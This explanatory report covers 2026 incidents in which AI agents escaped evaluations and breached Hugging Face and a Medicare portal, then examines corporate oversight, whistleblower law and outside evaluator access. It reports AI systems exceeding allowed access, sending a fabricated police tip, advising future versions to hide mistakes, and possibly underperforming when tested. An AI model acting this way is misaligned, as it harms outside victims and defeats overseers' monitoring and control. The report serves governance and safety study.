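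On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI to look again at the evaluation. At first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff compared their findings with Hugging Face's evidence, concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the attack, and began shutting down the evaluation. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Hugging Face did not get an explanation until roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

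In OpenAI's account, on-call staff and incident responders made the decisions before the breach. OpenAI (2026) describes a role for the Safety and Security Committee only afterwards, overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI pointed to this review when executives at other AI companies demanded more details. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so briefings on major releases would not have brought it to the committee's attention. The Critical threshold would have required safeguards during development, but OpenAI first determined on 7 August that a model might have reached it, and that was a different model, Astra.

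Guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 would have given these early warnings more weight. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI.) By this definition, OpenAI had control incidents before it let the evaluations resume on 7 July. The guidance also advises companies to assess the risks before a run, and to start or resume it only when leadership is satisfied, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance is voluntary, however, and managers who do not understand a warning may be satisfied too easily.

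OpenAI took several days to shut down the prototype and its related models. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models had stopped, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. It then slowed its wider research, and on 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August. Altman said it was "a good time to slow down", and Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said things were still very far from normal, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported.

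In September, a model again reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. This time the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and barring the models from the internet during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

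### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's three breaches

Hugging Face at least noticed the attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's public health benefits. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the notification 84 days after the breach, which would date the breach to 18 June. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for most of that time, but it then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A company needs some time to confirm what its agents did, but it can warn the owner of an affected system before it has finished.

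Anthropic did not find its own three breaches, the earliest from April, until it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. It disclosed them about a week later. The review covered hacking evaluations, so it would not have caught everything. According to an Anthropic statement cited by TechRadar, a Claude model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and this went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. The article's author is an executive at a security company and has a commercial interest in such incidents, but these delays are not unusual.

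Manifold Security, another firm that sells protection against AI agents, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Manifold could not count incidents nobody had disclosed, so the true median delay may well be longer.

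By this standard, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach very quickly, ten days after the attack began. But Hugging Face had already published its own account and gone to the police, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret. The victims of Anthropic's breaches had noticed nothing, so the timing of disclosure depended entirely on when Anthropic looked at its own records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from the companies responsible, the companies they had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had laws requiring companies to report incidents.

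### Can a company oversee itself?

The argument that internal oversight is enough has three premises. Insiders know more about a trial than anyone else. They have good reason to avoid a disaster, which could ruin the company and hurt them personally. And they have stopped trials, at considerable cost, when no law required it.

Insiders have the best evidence. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the safety testing of the leading models happens inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, for example, found its breaches in its own transcripts. But a company can have the evidence without anyone in charge understanding it. At OpenAI, one team saw forbidden internet access in May, the staff on call saw suspicious activity in June, and the leaders who might have connected the two did not realise how serious it was. Hugging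 Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although it knew less about the agents.

Insiders can also act faster than anyone else. No regulator could have reviewed September's alert within three minutes. On 27 June the staff on call needed a reason to stop the evaluation, but OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

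OpenAI says that, in a simulation of the July incident, its new system could have raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company built the system after studying that incident, so the simulation is weak evidence of how it would handle the next one. The September alert is more persuasive because it came from a real, unplanned escape, although the model did reach the internet.

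AI companies have reasons to prevent disasters, and OpenAI now spends heavily on doing so. It estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But when a trial goes wrong, much of the damage falls on others, such as Hugging Face or the users of a government website. A company that slows down to protect them bears the cost itself and may lose customers and investors to a faster competitor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI over this and other incidents, accuses it of putting growth ahead of safety.

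Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause promise illustrate the conflict. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". An honest finding that a model was dangerous could have forced Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Kaplan, the officer responsible for the policy, said the company could not make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

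This defence has some force. If the most careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. A modest promise that a company keeps may be better than a strict one that tempts it to misread its own tests. But the defence also undermines the idea that internal oversight is enough. If Anthropic cannot reasonably stop unless its competitors stop too, none of its officers or trustees can solve the problem. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust, so the bodies meant to hold Anthropic to its promise presumably agreed to remove it.

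Companies can also weaken a rule without changing it. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. Critics, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work on their own for long periods. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model.

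Companies have stopped some trials, but outsiders rarely hear about trials that someone wanted to stop and couldn't. Anthropic halted its hacking evaluations and OpenAI delayed its most important training for weeks, both after their models had broken out. Before the breach, OpenAI had let the evaluation continue in June and restarted it within two days in July.

The best evidence in the companies' favour is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably keep to the scope of its tasks in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision before any customer had used the model. No regulator ordered it, and OpenAI gave up a new product while competitors were releasing theirs. But the decision was about a release, and OpenAI had already trained the model and run it in tests. The company was also under intense scrutiny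 after the Hugging Face breach and had paused its training only days before, so nobody can know whether it would have made the same choice in other circumstances.

Managers seem to have made all these decisions. Neither OpenAI's board committee nor Anthropic's Trust is publicly known to have stopped a trial that the chief executive wanted to continue. That may be because the executives were cautious enough, or because the committee and the trustees did not know what was happening. In November 2026 the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the regulation of AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include controls on training and internal deployment, and a power to stop.

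OpenAI could have prevented the breach with a better internal system. By 27 June, its staff had already traced the suspicious activity to the right evaluation. Someone on the team may have thought the on-call staff were wrong to let it run. That person would have had to appeal to more senior people, perhaps a board committee that had never heard of the model, and explain why a test that had not yet harmed anyone should stop.

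## How an employee can raise a concern, and what protects them

Months before the Hugging Face breach, at least two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI, and the letter relies on reporting by the New York Times. If the account is right, executives who could have acted on the warning put the schedule first.

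An employee whose managers refuse to act can use an internal reporting channel, report to a public authority, or tell an outside evaluator or the press. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer may dismiss them for almost any reason or none. Dismissing someone for raising a concern is illegal only if a particular law forbids it. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on what the employee reports, whom she tells, and sometimes what her job is.

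### Four ways to raise a concern

An employee who raises an objection with a manager keeps the information inside the company, so a confidentiality agreement rarely prevents it. This is also the quickest way to stop a trial, if the manager agrees. But the manager does not have to record the objection or pass it on, and may be the person who wanted the trial.

An employee can report a concern to someone other than her manager through an internal channel, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee. Whoever receives the report usually has to record it and look into it. Confidentiality agreements normally allow this kind of report. But companies keep some projects secret from most of their own staff, so an employee who takes her concern to a friend in another department may break a rule even if she tells no one outside the company.

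A report to a public authority, such as California's attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission, takes confidential information out of the company. Many agreements expressly permit such reports, and a California employer may not use an agreement to stop an employee from reporting a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. An employee who reads only the broad wording of her contract may not know this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourages people from reporting.

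If the employee goes to an outside evaluator or a journalist, the confidentiality agreement usually applies in full. A company can let its staff talk to an evaluator. In October 2026, Anthropic said employees should share information with METR except on certain subjects, such as the architecture of its models, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Companies do not normally give staff the same freedom with journalists.

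Employees can still speak publicly about AI in general. In July 2026, more than a thousand people working at the top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Neither statement depended on a company secret. The researcher in the pension trial is in a harder position, because she cannot describe her concern without revealing what she learned at work.

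### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from revealing information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and uses only public facts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned.

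*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. Existing law gave him little help. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI removed the ban from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower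 laws were not enough because they protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

The companies met some of these demands. OpenAI set up a hotline and published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. In 2025 California passed a law that specifically protects employees of AI companies. But neither the companies nor the state gave employees a general right to take confidential information to the press when everything else has failed.

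Kokotajlo also had an advantage that later critics lacked, because the threat to his shares was in a written agreement that journalists could read and OpenAI could not deny. It is much harder to prove why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denied the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

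### California's two statutes

SB 53, a 2025 California law, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, or signing contracts that would prevent such reports.

The law protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. A member of a company's safety team would probably qualify, but a product researcher or an outside contractor would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards.

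The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological or similar weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

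The breach of Hugging Face was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was probably far below $1 billion. An OpenAI employee who saw the agents take over an internal system on 5 July could have argued that they might do much worse. To win a case, she would have had to persuade a court that this belief was reasonable at the time.

SB 53 also protects an employee who reports that her company is violating SB 53 itself, whatever the size of the danger. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee whose job the law covers can report her company for ignoring its framework without having to predict a catastrophe.

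AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees a way to report such dangers and violations anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee who made the report on the investigation every month, and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. This could bring a concern to a board that would otherwise never hear of it. But anonymity is weak protection if only three people have read the transcripts, since a manager could easily guess which of them complained. A quarterly report may also reach the directors long after a short trial has ended.

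California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects far more people because it covers employees in any job and industry and sets no minimum size of harm. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of a law or regulation, not merely think that her company is doing something wrong. She does not have to be right, and the statute protects her even if reporting problems is part of her normal work.

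An employee who sues under either statute must first show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. Shifting the burden to the company helps the employee considerably, because the company has most of the evidence about its own motives. She may still spend years without her old job before a court decides.

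### Revealing trade secrets to officials and lawyers

An employee may worry more about a lawsuit than about dismissal. An unreleased model's design or the instructions for a trial may be a trade secret, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue people who reveal such secrets.

The same Act gives an employee immunity from trade-secret claims, under federal and state law, if she reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. She may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, so the public cannot read it. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, so it protects more kinds of workers than SB 53 does. If an employer does not mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that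 employee under the Act.

The immunity does not cover a disclosure to a journalist or an outside evaluator, and it gives the employee no right to open files she was not allowed to see. It also does not stop the company from dismissing her, so a whistleblower often needs two protections, one against a lawsuit and one against losing her job.

### European law

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

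The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

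She may also go to the press if she has reported to an authority and received no adequate response within the deadline, usually three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the problem, or that she would face retaliation for reporting to it. No California statute offers AI employees anything similar.

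The table shows whom an employee may tell under each law, provided that her report concerns a subject the law covers.

| Whom she tells | California's section 1102.5 | California's SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Depends on national law |
| An internal reporting channel | Protected if the recipient can investigate or correct the problem | Protected | Protected |
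| A public authority | Protected | Protected if she tells the state attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if the authority is responsible for such reports |
| An outside evaluator | Not normally protected | Not normally protected | Not normally protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only under the conditions for going public |

### The bill before Congress

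The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill that Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law, or security failures that could let someone steal AI technology. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger that AI might pose to public safety, even if nobody had broken the law. The danger could be much smaller than a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific"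 standard for government employees for decades.

The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration. According to The Legal 500, the bill covers contractors as well as current and former employees, but Sayidali and colleagues suggest that only a later version covers contractors. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

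In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If the present Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grassley's party lost its Senate majority in the November elections. The bill's Democratic sponsors could still take it up.

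Congress could also weaken the existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal that would replace the frontier AI safety laws of California (SB 53), New York and Illinois with federal rules. The proposal is based on a draft that has its own whistleblower protections, but it is unclear whether SB 53's provisions for employees would survive alongside them.

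### What the researcher in the pension trial may say

If the pension trial takes place in California and the researcher knows it is lawful, neither California statute protects any of her four options, including the objection she has already made to her manager. The company could dismiss her immediately for that objection. A company policy against retaliation might help her, but only if a court treated it as a binding promise.

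SB 53 would not help her even if her job qualified. The trial has 20,000 users, so they would have to lose more than $50,000 each on average for the damage to exceed $1 billion. The loss would also have to come from one of the kinds of incident the law lists. She could not report a breach of the company's safety framework either, because the trial complied with it.

But the researcher is probably not certain that the trial is lawful. Federal and state consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive business practices, and the company hid the agents' purpose from the users. If she reasonably believes hiding it was illegal, section 1102.5 protects her when she complains to her manager, a colleague with the power to investigate, or a government agency. It protects her even if a court later decides that the trial was legal.

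The employee has a much stronger claim if she writes that the company appears to be deceiving its customers and that she believes this is illegal. If she says only that the trial is unkind and ought to stop, the company can argue that she reported no violation. Before writing, she could show the agents' instructions to a lawyer and ask whether the trial is illegal. The trade-secret immunity would probably cover this disclosure, because she would be making it to investigate a suspected violation.

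The law would help her more if she worked for the company in Paris and the users were European. The AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A trial in which a system secretly talked people out of their pensions might well break the ban, and the transcript she read would be good evidence of the harm.

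Grassley's bill would do little for her if the trial were lawful, because a court might not consider the loss of a pension, though serious, a danger to public health or safety. New York's whistleblower law, which Sayidali and colleagues single out because it does not require a legal violation, has the same problem. These laws cover disasters better than ordinary mistreatment of people in experiments. A law that protected her would have to cover serious breaches of research ethics, and legislators would first have to decide which ethical rules a private company must follow.

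If she told a journalist or an outside evaluator without permission, she would have almost no protection in California, even if the trial were illegal. This is unfortunate, because a journalist could publish in time to warn the remaining users, whereas a regulator might need months. There are some good reasons for the rule, since a regulator can check the facts in confidence before anyone suffers, while a mistaken employee who goes public could do lasting damage. But these reasons depend on some regulator having the authority and expertise to deal with her complaint, and for a lawful trial there may be none.

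### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a well-known paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Wang had signed the July letter calling for slower development.

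According to Hindustan Times, which gives the fullest account, Balesni argued inside OpenAI over the summer against new designs that would let models reason for longer without writing their reasoning down. He discussed this with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a written proposal to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

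METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the breach, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks.

OpenAI's security staff called several employees to meetings, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies that he gave The Information any confidential material.

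The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them because of their work on safety. Korbak says a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to Associated Press (2026), Balesni believes the company punished all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

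Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. Financial Express reports that she had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that raising concerns played no part in its decision. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. In its public statement, the company referred to a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' account had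 left out.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an internal investigation, and that some of them had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI also acknowledged that they had criticised its decisions when it praised their willingness to speak up in its statement. But it has not publicly identified any secret they revealed, anyone who received it or any rule they broke. The researchers have not produced a document showing that their criticism led to their dismissal.

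The three had been criticising OpenAI for months, and they were dismissed after a leak investigation rather than after a particular objection. This timing fits OpenAI's account, but a company that wanted to get rid of critics might also use a leak investigation to do so. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying little in public, but those reasons would not explain why, if the researchers' account is right, it gave them no written explanation.

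OpenAI's policies from the summer of 2026 would show whether it had forbidden Signal, disappearing messages or unsupervised talks with evaluators. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers say that the company was still developing its procedures during the METR investigation, so there may have been no clear rule to break. If Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt was recorded, the record would show what it covered. Wang's requests to the IT department and the log of the emails she opened would be just as easy to check.

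The Signal messages would be the most direct evidence of a leak. But if they have disappeared from Greenblatt's phone too, OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni may all be unable to prove whether he received a secret. Investigators could then check how OpenAI treated employees who used Signal in the same way but had not criticised the company. The researchers' account would be much more plausible if those employees kept their jobs, and OpenAI's would be stronger if it had dismissed them for it.

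Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. In a California court, they would have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. A lawsuit could force the company to hand over internal messages.

It is uncertain whether the researchers made any protected reports. SB 53 might cover Balesni's warning to a board member or an executive, if his job qualified and he had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. It would not cover his or Korbak's conversations with Greenblatt or METR, because neither is a public authority or a responsible person inside OpenAI. Both men say those conversations were the reason OpenAI gave them. An employee whose job includes dealing with evaluators may therefore be doing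 some of the company's most important safety work without legal protection.

The twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. As members of the minority, they could not force OpenAI to reply by their deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI is not known to have published a reply. From January 2027, their party will control the House and its committees, which can demand documents by subpoena. None of the three researchers is known to have sued.

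Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because the remaining employees do not know exactly what the three did wrong. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The writer of the newsletter thezvi, a frequent critic of OpenAI, replied that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that clear rules would be an early test.

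## Outside evaluators admitted by agreement

Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say the company objected to how they had dealt with outside evaluators. OpenAI itself had invited those evaluators. An AI company can let outsiders check its trials whenever it likes, but it usually makes them sign a contract first. The contract specifies which models they may test, which employees they may question and how much of their findings they may publish.

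### Four kinds of outside assessment

In the most familiar kind of outside evaluation, the company lets evaluators use a nearly finished model through an interface, and they give it tasks and score the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests on hacking, biology and deception. For some of them, OpenAI provided versions without the usual safeguards or let evaluators read the model's chain of thought.

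Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. On 9 July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Two days later, agents in one of OpenAI's own evaluations began attacking Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more capable prototype was mainly responsible, so the attack does not prove Apollo wrong. However, no test of GPT-5.6 Sol alone could have revealed that OpenAI was running a dangerous evaluation with another model.

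Some outsiders check a company's reasoning instead of running their own tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be dangerous to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside organisations had the computers and expertise to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method and results, and changed its procedure in response. A reviewer can show that a company's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, but may never know if the company has left something out.

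An incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong, so the investigators know roughly where to look. They work through logs and transcripts to find out what happened and why. They can explain one failure in detail without learning how many others there have been.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to its staff and systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do serious damage during internal deployment, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model that recognises that it is being tested may also behave better than usual.

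Training records can also contain warnings that are hard to find by only sending questions to the finished model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began advising future versions of itself to hide mistakes from users.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Jacob Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026, distinguishes three things a company can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper defines three access levels based on the first two.

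At the first level, evaluators have "black-box" access: they see only what goes into the model and what comes out, and the company tells them very little else. If the model completes a dangerous task, they can conclude that it is capable of it. They can conclude much less from a failure, because a better prompt might have succeeded, or the model might have detected the test and performed below its ability.

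At the second level, evaluators get substantial information about the model and "grey-box" access, which lets them see or change some of what happens inside it. They might read its reasoning or give it some extra training before they test it again. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it can't do the task, because the evaluators have ruled out some other explanations, whether accidental or deliberate.

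The third level, "white-box" access, includes the model's weights and internal calculations, along with comprehensive information. Evaluators can retrain the model, much as someone who stole it would, and look inside it for abilities it doesn't display. This gives them the best grounds for saying that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though a better method that they missed might still reveal one. It also creates the greatest security risk.

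These levels cover little of the company beyond its model. In the auditing paper discussed earlier, Brundage and colleagues grade how confident an outsider can be in an audit's conclusions. Their first assurance level is a time-limited audit of a particular system, roughly like the outside assessments AI companies already arrange. The auditor can conclude that the system met a standard when they examined it, provided the company supplied honest information.

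At the second level, which the paper treats as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors examine the company's wider practices and rely less on its word. They can conclude that these practices broadly match the company's claims. The third level requires deeper and more sustained access, so auditors would probably discover a serious omission. The fourth is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Governments might want this degree of confidence before relying on such verification in a treaty.

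An evaluator can have extensive access and still provide little assurance. Someone who spends two weeks with one model's weights may learn more about that model than anyone else outside the company, yet not know whether the company is training a more dangerous one elsewhere.

### What the 2026 agreements allow

Anthropic announced the broadest agreement on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also in the early stages of working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test models and check that they behave as intended.

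Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

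OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described four pilots. Apollo is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in one large training run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is assessing the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal calculations of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

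Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in more detail than most of the other announcements do. In the table, "unclear" marks a term that has no clear public account. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and Faculty | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
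|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people; duration unclear | Unclear | Six people for four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI must approve the staff | Unclear |
| Systems open to them | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | More limited than METR's | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one reinforcement-learning run | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
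| Employees they may speak to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Unclear | Staff OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| Attestation | Unclear | Unclear | Apollo needs it to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Redaction right | Narrowly defined categories | Unclear | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Unclear |
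| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and to dispute them | Unclear | Yes, and to explain their effect on the conclusions | Unclear | Yes, if they significantly affected the conclusions | Unclear |
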